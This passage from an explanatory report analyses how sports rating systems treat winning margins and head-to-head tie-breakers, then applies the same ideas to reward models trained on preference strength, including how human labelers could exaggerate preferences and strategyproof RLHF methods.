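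The head-to-head rule also lets two teams eliminate a third. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (Csató, 2022) gives the example of Denmark and Sweden at the 2004 European Championship. Before they met in their last group match, each had four points, Italy had two and Bulgaria had none. Two teams would advance. If Denmark and Sweden drew and Italy beat Bulgaria, three teams would have five points. All the matches between those three would have been draws, so the goals scored in them would decide which two advanced.

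| Denmark v Sweden | Denmark's goals | Sweden's goals | Italy's goals | Teams sure to advance if Italy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Sweden and Italy |
| 1–1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Sweden |
| 2–2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Denmark and Sweden |

The match finished 2–2, which eliminated Italy regardless of its result against Bulgaria. Both teams denied any arrangement, and the score alone can't prove one, since 2–2 is a common enough result. If overall goal difference had been the tiebreaker, a draw wouldn't have guaranteed both teams' places, because Italy could have passed Denmark by beating Bulgaria by three. But Italy would then have needed a big win against a team that was already out, creating a milder version of the temptation in Bauchi.

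Csató simulated the groups of the 2024 European Championship a million times under each of three match schedules. Breaking ties by head-to-head results before goal difference raised the chance that a last-round match would be open to collusion by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, and changing the order of the matches hardly helped. This is because some head-to-head results are already fixed before the last round, while an outside team's overall goal difference can still change. Any arrangement that is safe for the colluding teams under goal difference is therefore also safe under head-to-head, but not always the other way round.

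These figures count opportunities to collude, some of which are not very tempting. In the most common type, a team with two wins agrees to lose to a team with one win by a score that lets both finish above a third team. Germany and Italy were in this position at the 2017 European Under-21 Championship, where a 4–2 win for Italy would have put both through. But Germany would have won the group with a draw, so it had little need for a deal. Italy won 1–0. Teams colluding carefully would have been unlikely to choose that score, because it would have eliminated Italy if the Czech Republic had won its match.

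Head-to-head results can also settle a place too early. Before the last round of a 2020–21 Nations League group, France led Portugal by three points and had the better record in their two matches, so France was certain to finish first and Portugal second. Portugal had the better goal difference and could still have hoped to win the group under FIFA's rule, which puts goal difference first. *How to avoid uncompetitive games?* (Csató, 2022) simulates the next season's top division and finds that FIFA's rule usually cuts the chance that a team's place is fixed before the last round by about five percentage points. The loss of fairness is smaller: for any given pair of neighbouring places, exactly two teams finish level on points and the two rules order them differently in 1.8 to 3.8% of simulations.

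Csató concludes that organisers should prefer goal difference. That seems right for a division of strong national teams, which Csató acknowledges has no real underdogs. But neither set of simulations measures how much teams would run up the score against weak opponents. In a group with one very weak team, two contenders that expect to beat it may compete to beat it by more. Using head-to-head results instead removes that contest if one contender beat the other.

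## College lacrosse and the choice between caps, tapers and win-only ratings

Coaches in American men's college lacrosse have been looking for a rating that counts goals without rewarding teams for running up the score. The two teams in a game score about 23 goals combined. As in basketball, conference champions qualify automatically for the national tournament and a committee picks the other teams, usually seven or eight. In 2025 that committee still consulted the RPI, the win-only formula that college basketball had replaced with the NET.

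A panel of coaches spent four years testing more than a dozen replacements on 20 years of results. Two came from its adviser Lawrence Feldman, who ran a lacrosse ratings website from 1997 to 2019, and data analyst Matthew Bomparola. Feldman and Bomparola's *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* described the first in August 2025, and their *Technical Overview of Safe3Step (S3S)* described the second that October.

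### What scores add to a 15-game season

Feldman counts 77 men's teams in the top division, each playing 15 or 16 games, so a team meets at most about a fifth of the others. Between equal teams, a win-loss result keeps 64% of the information in the margin, so 15 results carry as much information as nine or ten margins. A baseball team plays at least 55 games, and their results carry as much information as about 35 margins, so baseball ratings can do without scores much more easily than lacrosse ratings can.

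To show how fragile the RPI is, Feldman and Bomparola reversed the result of one close early-season game between Delaware and Lafayette, neither of which was a contender. Six of the RPI's top 15 teams changed places, compared with only two, Army and Towson, in Feldman and Bomparola's own margin rating. Turning a one-goal win into a one-goal loss changes the margin by only two goals, but it reverses the win-loss result. That stability helps a rating that measures strength, but it is less clearly an advantage when the tournament is supposed to reward winning.

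### Powerwise and its seven-goal cap

Powerwise compares each team with the other 76 and gives a point to the winner of each comparison. If the two teams have played each other, the one with the better record in those games gets the point. If they haven't played or their record is level, the point goes to the team with the higher winning percentage against opponents they share. The Power Rating, which uses margins, decides only the comparisons that neither test settles. Of Yale's comparisons in one season, head-to-head games settled 14, common opponents 37 and the Power Rating 25. Between 2013 and 2024, the first two tests would have settled about 59% of all comparisons.

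The Power Rating is essentially the least-squares rating from Massey's thesis with an adjustment for home advantage. It ignores goals beyond a margin of seven. Feldman and Bomparola say they picked that number intuitively, and the committee could change it. The average margin in men's lacrosse is about six goals, so if margins follow a normal curve, roughly a third of games exceed the cap.

Putting capped margins straight into least squares can lower a team's rating after a big win. Suppose the cap is seven goals, A beats B by seven and B beats C by seven. The ratings are then +7, 0 and −7, so A should beat C by 14. If A wins by 20, the cap turns this into a seven-goal win, and the ratings become +4.7, 0 and −4.7.

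The same thing happens to any favourite rated more than seven goals above its opponent, however well it plays, so a strong team would do better not to schedule very weak opponents. Colley's win-only equations create a similar incentive. The cap gives Powerwise a penalty for playing weak teams, although Feldman and Bomparola list it as having none. They could remove the penalty by treating a capped result as a win by *at least* seven, which the favourite's rating already predicts.

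Late goals still count until the margin reaches the cap. One extra goal in a 15-game season raises a team's Power Rating by about 0.07. In 2024, Maryland and Cornell had identical ratings to two decimal places, and Cornell finished one point behind Georgetown and Denver in the final Powerwise list. A late goal could therefore matter, but only when head-to-head games and results against common opponents don't separate two teams.

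Feldman and Bomparola also compared Powerwise's picks with the committee's. The two differed on 13 places between 2013 and 2024, with no differences in 2023 or 2024. In those cases, Powerwise's picks had tended to post better scores against opponents of a given strength. This is weak evidence that they were better choices, because Powerwise's picks are already based partly on scores.

### Safe3Step's claim about blowouts

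Safe3Step starts with the same Power Ratings and uses them only to decide what each result is worth:

points for a win = 25 − (top team's rating − opponent's rating)

points for a loss = −(top team's rating − opponent's rating)

The constant 25 is roughly the gap between the best and worst teams. The method adjusts for home field by 0.73 points, scales each team's total to a 16-game season, and ranks the teams. It then goes down the list once, swapping adjacent teams if the lower one has the better head-to-head record.

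In 2025, Virginia's 17–13 win over Michigan was worth 21.71 points before the home-field adjustment. Its 25–8 win over Richmond was worth only 19.82, with no direct credit for the 17-goal margin. Its 15–14 loss to Duke subtracted 2.01 points.

Feldman and Bomparola go further and say that Safe3Step "isn't vulnerable to score inflating gamesmanship", because a team that runs up the score makes its opponent look weaker and so reduces the value of its own win. We can test this on two invented conferences of three teams each. In one, A beats C by three and D by seven, and C beats D by four. In the other, E beats B by two and F by five, and B beats F by three. The only game between the conferences is A against B, which A wins by either two or seven. In either case the margins are consistent with one another, so the ratings fit them exactly.

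| | A beats B by 2 | A beats B by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for A's win over B | 23 | 18 |
| A's total, scaled to 16 games | 336 | 309 |
| E's total, scaled to 16 games | 344 | 264 |

The five extra goals reduce the value of A's win, as Feldman and Bomparola say, and they reduce A's total, but they still lift A past E. The A–B game is the only evidence about how the conferences compare, so a bigger win for A lowers the ratings of every team E has beaten. The cap of seven that Feldman and Bomparola suggest in a footnote, to deal with any remaining temptation to run up the score, wouldn't help here because no margin exceeds seven.

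The example is deliberately extreme. About half of real lacrosse games are between teams from different conferences, so no single game has this much influence. To see what happens in a fuller schedule, we can rewrite a team's average points per game, leaving out the home-field adjustment, as

25 × winning percentage + opponents' average rating − top team's rating

The last term is the same for every team, so margins can affect the order only through the opponents' ratings. If A scores extra goals against B, B's rating falls. A's rating rises, and so do the ratings of A's other opponents, because their results against A now look better. If all 77 teams play the same number of games, these effects almost cancel. Averaged over the whole schedule, an extra goal lowers the scoring team's season total by 1/77 of a point, and the leading teams' totals reach about 250. The loss is usually larger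 against opponents from the team's own conference, and against outsiders it can become a small gain.

Safe3Step resists running up the score fairly well, mainly because a team's own margins hardly affect its total rather than because it punishes blowouts. Wins Above Bubble, in basketball, is protected in much the same way.

A win can lower a team's scaled total in Safe3Step. Feldman and Bomparola say that the system never punishes a team for winning, but this is true only of the raw total. Virginia had 217.69 points from 14 games, or 248.79 after scaling. Another win, over a team rated 15 below the top, would add ten points to the raw total but lower the scaled total to about 243.

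They also criticize the RPI for rewarding losses to strong teams. Hampton, which lost all 13 of its games in 2024, would have jumped from 76th to 38th if it had lost to teams from the powerful Atlantic Coast Conference instead. Safe3Step has the same weakness. A team that always loses to opponents rated three below the top averages −3 points a game, and a team whose opponents average 15 below the top would have to win 48% of its games to match that.

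### Four uses of a ranking

In a framework published in November 2026, Feldman separates four tasks that a ranking may have to do:

- prediction, which estimates who will win future games, and which later results can test;
- retrospective evaluation, which judges what teams have achieved so far;
- selection, which decides who enters the tournament and may combine past results with other considerations;
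- seeding, which arranges the chosen teams in the bracket, usually with more weight on predicted strength.

Feldman argues that one formula may not suit all four tasks or every sport, and doesn't name a best method. The Power Rating suits prediction and seeding. Safe3Step, which credits wins according to the opponent's quality, is closer to a retrospective evaluation. Powerwise puts results first and falls back on predicted strength, which makes its final ranking harder to interpret.

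A late goal would also matter less if selection and seeding used different ratings. If margins affected only seeding, running up the score could get a team an easier first opponent but couldn't get it into the tournament.

### Formulas for counting a margin

A designer who does want to use margins has several options between ignoring them and counting every point. Powerwise's hard cap is the simplest, and Feldman and Bomparola suggest taking a root of the margin as a possible alternative. FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for its statistical forecasts, used a logarithm in its ratings of professional football teams. Paine (2015), in *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*, reprints Nate Silver's original explanation of the formula, and Morse writes out the whole update in one line. In this report's terms it is

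rating change = 20 × ln(margin + 1) × 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating)) × (result − expected score)

The logarithm is the taper, and the fraction corrects for favourites, who tend to win by more than they lose by. If the rating multiplied each change only by a function of the margin, Elo's gains and losses would no longer balance, and favourites' ratings would creep upwards. The fraction counters this by shrinking the change when a favourite wins and enlarging it when an underdog does.

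A team rated 1600 playing one rated 1400 gains 13.4 rating points if it wins by 20 and drops 50.9 if it loses by 20. FiveThirtyEight converts 25 rating points into one point of expected margin, so this favourite should win by eight on average. Pro-Football-Reference's *The P-F-R Win Probability Model* puts the standard deviation of professional football margins around the betting line at 13.45. If the sizes of the favourite's wins and losses follow a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, and it wins 76% of the time as Elo expects, it would gain an average of about 1.9 rating points per game without the correction and about 0.4 with it, even though it is accurately rated.

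FiveThirtyEight's formula does not compare the margin of victory with an expected margin, so a winner's rating always rises, unlike in DUPR. Professional football teams also had no reason to manipulate their ratings, because they reach the playoffs on their league records.

Massey uses another kind of taper. CIF Southern Section's *Massey Ratings* (2019) explains that the system converts each score into the probability that the winner is the better team. A 27–24 win might become 58% and a 45–14 win 98%. Large margins bring diminishing returns because no probability can exceed 100%. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 points reproduces both figures almost exactly, but Massey's actual conversion must use more than the margin, because a team that typically wins 24–10 may rate above one that wins 49–31.

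A designer can also sort margins into bands. Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, assigns each band a score between 0 and 1 and then updates ratings as Elo does:

rating change = K × (band score − expected band score)

K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. One version for professional football uses bands of 1–5 points, 6–10 points and more than 10. Szczecinski sets the scores with a neat shortcut based on home advantage. Home teams won by more than ten points 1.58 times as often as visitors did, but they won by one to five points only 1.16 times as often. Since playing at home makes a team slightly stronger, a band in which home teams are more over-represented is better evidence of strength. The formula is

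band score for a win = 1/2 + 1/2 × log(home-to-away ratio in the band) / log(home-to-away ratio in the top band)

This gives 0.66 for a narrow win, 0.75 for a middling one and 1 for a big one, compared with 0.5 for a draw.

The table shows, for each design, what percentage of the credit for a 30-point win over an equal opponent comes from the 1st, 5th, 15th and 30th points of margin. Credit here means the gain over a draw, m is the margin, and the cap is the 21-point limit that Wolfe used in the BCS.

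| Design | Credit for a win by m | 1st point | 5th point | 15th point | 30th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-only | the same for any win | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cap at 21 | m, up to 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Logarithm (FiveThirtyEight) | ln(m + 1) | 20% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Square root | √m | 18% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Probability (approximating Massey) | Φ(m/15) − 0.5 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
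| Bands (G-Elo) | 0.16, 0.25 or 0.5 | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full margin | m | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

A hard cap removes the reward for the 30th point of a winning margin, but makes the 15th worth more than it would be if the full margin counted. The tapers always leave a small reward for scoring again. Under FiveThirtyEight's rule, the 30th point against an equal opponent adds a third of an Elo point, or about 0.013 points of expected margin in a later game. That seems too little to justify risking an injury, but basketball coaches have kept their starters in for gains not much bigger.

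The main weakness of bands, which their row doesn't show, is that some points count far more than others. The 6th point of the margin is worth 18% of the total and the 11th is worth 50%, so a team leading by ten has a strong reason to score once more, and its opponent has an equally strong reason to stop it. Football teams chasing a particular goal difference are in the same position.

Bands do make it easy to correct for misleading late scores. Szczecinski gives an example from ice hockey, where a team trailing near the end often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which lets the leading team score into an empty net. A rater who knows this can move the result down from a big win to a narrow one. But somebody has to decide which goals to discount.

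### Tests of forecasting accuracy

The broadest comparison is still *Ranking rankings*, which found that using scores usually helped in the two college sports. It covered 56 seasons of college football, 22 of college basketball, 32 of professional basketball and 112 of major-league baseball. The study divided each season's games into 20 groups and predicted each group from the other 19. In college football, least squares and a method based on random walks between teams did significantly better than the rest. Because the predictions could draw on later games, the test measures how well a method reconstructs a season more than how well it would have forecast one in progress.

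Feldman and Bomparola cite a second study as showing that scores improve prediction, but its evidence is less direct. In *Hybrid Paired Comparison Analysis* (2005), Annis and Craig argue that win-only and score-only models both give unsatisfactory rankings in common situations, and they propose a hybrid that uses both wins and scores. The hybrid beat its competitors in simulations, and they illustrated it on two college football seasons. This supports combining wins with scores, but they didn't test the hybrid's forecasts of real games. The hybrid was hard to compute, and Annis offers a simpler version in *Dimension Reduction for Hybrid Paired Comparison Models*.

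Harville (2003), in *The Selection or Seeding of College Basketball or Football Teams*, addressed the problem the lacrosse coaches face. He used least squares, along with a modified version that limits large margins so that teams have no incentive to run up the score. Using results from more than 4,000 regular-season basketball games, both versions predicted the margins of 93 postseason games in 2000 with a smaller typical error than the betting line, though 93 games is a small sample. Silver's test of FiveThirtyEight's ratings was less encouraging, with 51% of picks right against the point spread.

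Szczecinski tested margin bands on the second halves of five seasons in two sports. In professional American football, a version of Elo that used only wins, draws and losses predicted the right result in 63.75% of games, and the seven-category version did so in 66.56%. The difference is 18 games out of 640 (426 correct instead of 408), so luck may explain much of it. In English Premier League football, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.9%. A measure of the quality of the predicted probabilities improved slightly in both sports, which suggests that the bands help a little.

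None of these studies shows where to set the cap in lacrosse. Feldman warns that a low cap discards useful information, while a high one may add little and encourage bad sportsmanship. Feldman recommends testing the cap separately in each sport.

### The information a cap keeps

The normal model can give a rough idea of the cost. As before, d is the true difference between the teams and s is the standard deviation of the margin. The rating sees the exact margin if it lies between −c and c. Otherwise it sees only which side reached the cap. Write a for (−c − d)/s and b for (c − d)/s. The share of the margin's information that survives is

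share kept = [Φ(b) − Φ(a) + aφ(a) − bφ(b)] + φ(b)² / (1 − Φ(b)) + φ(a)² / Φ(a)

The part in square brackets comes from games that end inside the cap, and the other two terms come from games won or lost by at least the cap. If c is zero, the bracketed part becomes zero and the other two terms reduce to the win-only formula. The table sets s to 15 points, the college football value.

| Cap | Equal teams | Favourite 15 points better | Favourite 30 points better |
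|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points (two standard deviations) | 99% | 97% | 82% |
| 15 points (one standard deviation) | 94% | 82% | 47% |
| 7.5 points (half a standard deviation) | 83% | 65% | 28% |
| Zero (win-only) | 64% | 44% | 13% |

Capping margins at one standard deviation loses almost no information when the teams are equal. In a serious mismatch, the cap loses about half the information but still keeps more than three times as much as a win-only rating. The BCS gave up far more information than it needed to when it banned margins altogether in 2002.

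For lacrosse we have to guess the standard deviation, s. If it is five goals, Powerwise's cap of seven is 1.4 standard deviations, the same as Wolfe's 21-point cap in college football. The cap would keep 97% of the information when the teams are equal and 63% when the favourite is ten goals better. These figures assume that the rating treats a capped result as "at least seven", but Powerwise treats it as exactly seven, so it will do worse in mismatches.

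In another respect, the table overstates how much useful information caps discard, because it assumes that every point of margin is equally good evidence of strength, even after the game is decided. If some coaches have their teams stop scoring at that stage and others don't, the margin beyond the cap partly reflects the coaches' attitudes, so ignoring it removes some error along with the information. In KenPom's study of basketball rematches, late scoring in lopsided games predicted nothing, which suggests that little information may be lost.

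We can estimate how much padding makes a cap the better choice. Suppose a football team plays 12 games against opponents of known strength and pads its margin only after passing a 15-point cap, so its capped rating is unaffected. Against equal opponents, the capped margin is more accurate than the full margin once the padding averages more than about 1.1 points a game. Against opponents 30 points weaker, the padding has to average more than about 4.6 points a game, which is still less than one late touchdown.

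## Reward models trained on how much better one answer is

Reward models usually learn from labels that record only which of two answers is better, so correcting a spelling mistake and correcting a medical error each count as one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can make up for this. They call these labels ordinal, because the labels give only an order, and they call labels cardinal if they also measure how much better one answer is.

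The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 writes the better poem, and the models are otherwise identical. One developer cares more about the medical question and another about the poem. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their ordinal labels are identical. A training method that sees only these labels will choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model. Collecting more ordinal labels doesn't help, because the two sets will always match.

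Bradley–Terry infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose one answer over the other, but that frequency reflects how obvious the difference is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone will choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, but nearly everyone will also choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious mistake. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the developer can't observe how often people prefer each answer.

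These trade-offs between prompts happen in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The average loss (a measure of error that training tries to reduce) fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The proof shows that ordinal labels must sometimes lead to the wrong model, but not how often. It also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer could settle the example with another either-or question, by asking whether the medical improvement or the poetic one matters more.

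### Asking what the better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to ask labelers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of chatbot answers. They estimated that naming an amount added 6 to 10% to the time each pair took. Some judgments used a reference improvement as the unit of value instead of dollars.

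Labelers stated what they would pay but were never charged. Whitfill and Slocum point to economic research in which stated and real payments were fairly similar, but a labeler who states $50 for a slightly nicer poem loses nothing by it.

To use the payments, they replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

loss = (score of better answer − score of worse answer − stated payment)²

This is the least-squares method from Massey's thesis, with answers in place of teams and dollars in place of points. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the method always leads to the model the developer prefers, given enough labels and a constant value for each dollar.

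A model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error on held-out judgments than one trained on choices alone. Some of this difference may come from scale, because only the first model had learned to match the size of the payments. If the second model's score gaps were as large as the payments but almost uncorrelated with them, shrinking those gaps towards zero would by itself cut the error by nearly half. A fairer test would rescale the second model's gaps before comparing errors.

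Three fine-tuning experiments tested whether the payments lead to better models. In the first, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where payments met that standard 44 times and choices 16 times, with some overlap because some labelers liked both models equally. Whitfill and Slocum picked this design from several pilots after seeing promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

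The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of human labelers. Training on the exact gaps between its scores produced a 50% higher average reward than training on which answer it preferred. This shows that accurate ratings of preference strength are useful, but people's ratings contain errors.

The third experiment used the human payments to train a full chatbot model. The first four rows of the table show how often the model ranked the preferred answer higher, and the last row shows how often it beat GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts.

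| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments barely changed how many pairs the model got right, but it moved the model's successes away from style and towards the pairs people valued most, as cardinal labels should. The percentages look unstable, though. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the payment-trained model got 65% of all pairs right, and with a stronger penalty both models got 34%, well below chance.

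### A required gap or a heavier weight

Developers who have labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" usually keep the Bradley–Terry loss and modify it. Write "gap" for the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a gap into a probability. The plain loss is

−log σ(gap)

A developer can require a gap of at least roughly m, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

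−log σ(gap − m)

Or the developer can multiply the loss by a weight w, which has the same effect as including the pair w times:

−w × log σ(gap)

The AI company INF used weights in a 2024 reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. It first weighted the three levels of preference at 1, 2 and 3, then changed the weights to 1, 3 and 10 and reported better performance.

Suppose a reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, and A is labelled much better. The plain loss is 0.31. With a required gap of 3, the scores are two points short and the loss is 2.13. Weighting the plain loss by 3 gives 0.94, and weighting it by 10 gives 3.13. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards.

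| Current gap | Plain | Required gap of 3 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 9.53 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If the loss requires a minimum gap between the two answers' scores, training can keep widening the gap after the model has the answers in the right order, but the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap never exceeds 1 for a single label. If the loss is instead multiplied by a weight, the weight has its largest effect when the model gets a strong preference wrong, and the gradient shrinks quickly once the order is right.

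The two methods also produce different score gaps when labelers disagree. If 80% of them prefer A, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of 80%. Giving every label a weight of 3 leaves the gap at 1.39, because the labels on both sides are scaled equally. Requiring a gap of 3 from every label raises it to 4.10, which the formula would convert to 98%, so the scores no longer match the share of people who prefer each answer.

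*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the losses in eight such situations and argues that weights should be more robust to labeling errors, because errors are more common among slight preferences, which get the least weight. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but when a labeler deliberately overstates a preference, the error gets the most weight.

The size of the numbers is mostly guesswork. The phrase "much better" has no unit, so INF could change its top weight from 3 to 10 without collecting new labels, which came from an AI judge, GPT-4o. Its model led a public ranking of reward models in December 2024, but INF had also changed the model's scoring layer and averaged two models, and its figures don't show how much the weights contributed. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the levels equally by default, which assumes that each step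 up the scale is worth the same.

### From Llama 2 to adaptive margins

The best-known use of a required gap is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models. Meta's labelers chose the better of two answers and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or said they were unsure). Meta tried two sets of required gaps and measured how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the labelers had chosen.

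| Required gaps, strongest to weakest label | Significantly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was half a percentage point overall, and larger where one answer was clearly better. Meta thought those pairs mattered most for improving the model. But requiring a gap also pushed the scores towards two extremes, especially when the required gap was larger, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

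Meta removed the required gap for Llama 3 because it helped less as the team scaled up, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One possible reason, based on Meta's earlier data, is that labelers called far more pairs negligibly different as the Llama 2 models improved, and those pairs had a required gap of zero. The textbook also says that most developers who record how strongly labelers prefer an answer still train only on which answer they chose.

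Later researchers have tried to set a separate margin for each pair without asking labelers for a number. An early attempt, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), found that such a margin alone helped only slightly on pairs with strong preferences, because the differences there were already large.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) show a labeler two pairs of answers and ask which pair has the stronger preference, an either-or question that the two-prompt proof leaves out. The score gap in the weaker pair then becomes the required gap for the stronger one. In tests where AI evaluators supplied the preference strengths, one version of the method classified preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. It even beat a version that used the evaluators' actual score differences.

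That version compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones. A second version drew pairs at random, so strong preferences came up more often. It classified fewer preferences correctly overall but did better on the strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues found that this sampling was better for the quality of the model's own writing. A reward model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness, which supports Whitfill and Slocum's view that some pairs matter much more than others.

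Other methods take the margin from the model itself. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train reward models to judge role-playing chatbots. Their margin grows when the model, used as a text generator, assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. They report a 13% improvement over plain Bradley–Terry in ranking answers. However, their system also added and rewrote training data, and its margin measures the model's confidence rather than how strongly people prefer one answer.

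*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability for each possible rating of an answer, instead of a single score. It reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models. The new output format seems to account for most of the gain. Labelling answers as good, normal or bad raised the average on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. When the average included a fourth benchmark, three of the four model sizes did slightly worse with the labels than without them. As in Llama 2, the training pushes scores towards the ends of their range.

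### Labelers who overstate what they care about

Labelers who want the finished model to behave in a particular way have a reason to overstate some of their preferences.

Suppose two labelers, Ana and Ben, each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. On 96 of the pairs, each says they would pay $2 for the answer they prefer, which is the first in half the pairs and the second in the other half. The other four pairs concern a political question. If both are honest, Ana states $2 for the first answer in each of these pairs, and Ben states $3 for the second. If the developer averages their payments, counting those for the first answer as positive and those for the second as negative, each of the four pairs gets −$0.50 and the second answer wins.

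Ana can change this by multiplying her payments by five. Whitfill and Slocum guard against differences in scale by dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, or spread. The table shows the effect on the four political pairs.

| Ana's payments | Ana's label | Average with Ben | Ana's label after division | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +$2 | −$0.50 | +1.00 | −0.23 |
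| All 100 multiplied by five | +$10 | +$3.50 | +1.00 | −0.23 |
| Only the political four multiplied by five | +$10 | +$3.50 | +3.61 | +1.07 |

If Ana inflates all her labels fivefold, her spread also grows fivefold, and dividing by it cancels the exaggeration. If she inflates only the four payment labels, her spread rises from 2.00 to 2.77, so most of the exaggeration remains after the division and the first answer wins. Her other 96 labels shrink by 28%, which hardly matters to her if she doesn't care about those pairs.

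However large the amounts Ana states, her four labels can't exceed 5.1 after division, because they account for so much of the spread they are divided by. If she cared about only one pair in 1,000, the limit would be about 32. A cap on each payment, like the caps in football and lacrosse, would be stricter. But it would also reduce a sincere large payment to avoid dangerous medical advice, which is the information that willingness to pay was supposed to add.

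The choice of loss also affects how much a labeler gains by exaggerating. Suppose five people label one pair of answers, and four call A slightly better while one prefers B. The table shows the score gap in A's favour that minimizes each loss, depending on how much better the dissenter says B is. For the squared error, "slightly" means $1 and "much" means $10.

| Loss | Dissenter says B is slightly better | Dissenter says B is much better |
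|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Required gaps of 1 and 3 | 2.15 | 2.11 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Weights of 1 and 10 | 1.39 | −0.92 |
| Squared error | 0.60 | −1.20 |

The dissenter can overrule the other four with INF's top weight or the squared error. The squared error is the riskiest, since a payment has no upper limit. With a required gap, exaggerating achieves almost nothing, because no single label's push can exceed 1. Chittepu and colleagues' question is safer in one respect, because nobody can call every preference stronger than every other. But Ana could still say that her four pairs have the stronger preference each time they come up.

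### The cost of making honesty the best policy

Labelers can manipulate training even when they report only choices. Someone who slightly prefers A would honestly choose it in, say, 73% of repeated comparisons. If they choose it every time instead, the Bradley–Terry model will estimate a much stronger preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that preference training implicitly works like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. Voters can exploit that rule by ranking a strong rival last. The paper lists resistance to manipulation among the field's open problems.

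A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. In one example, the first labeler cares only about one quality of an answer, say brevity, and the second only about another, say warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A gives the two labelers a total of 1 and B gives them 3/4, so a method that maximizes the total chooses A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total drops to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, and the method chooses B. The first labeler's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

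The damage is much worse in another example, where a single labeler pretends to care strongly about a quality that matters to nobody. The resulting policy is almost worthless to the group.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method that prevents all such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of labelers. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that strategyproof rules can do little except follow one voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose five labelers have five different favourites, each worth 1 to the person who likes it and almost nothing to the others, and all five share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives the group a total of 4.95, but a rule that follows one labeler gives it only about 1.

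The paper's remedy is to estimate how much each labeler values each quality and take the median instead of the average. If three labelers value a quality at +1, +1 and −1, the average is +0.33. The third can lower it to −2.67 by claiming −10, but the median stays at +1. Because the method estimates these values from noisy choices, it is only approximately strategyproof. The bound on how much a labeler can gain by lying shrinks as each labeler judges more pairs, halving when the number of pairs quadruples.

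The median avoids the 1/k limit only if we assume that a policy can vary each quality independently of the others. This seems doubtful for chatbots, since an answer can't easily become both more thorough and shorter. The median also ignores how strong a labeler's preference is, even when the labeler reports it sincerely. If the third labeler really values the quality at −10, perhaps because they know the advice is dangerous, only the average reflects this.

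### Do paid labelers exaggerate?

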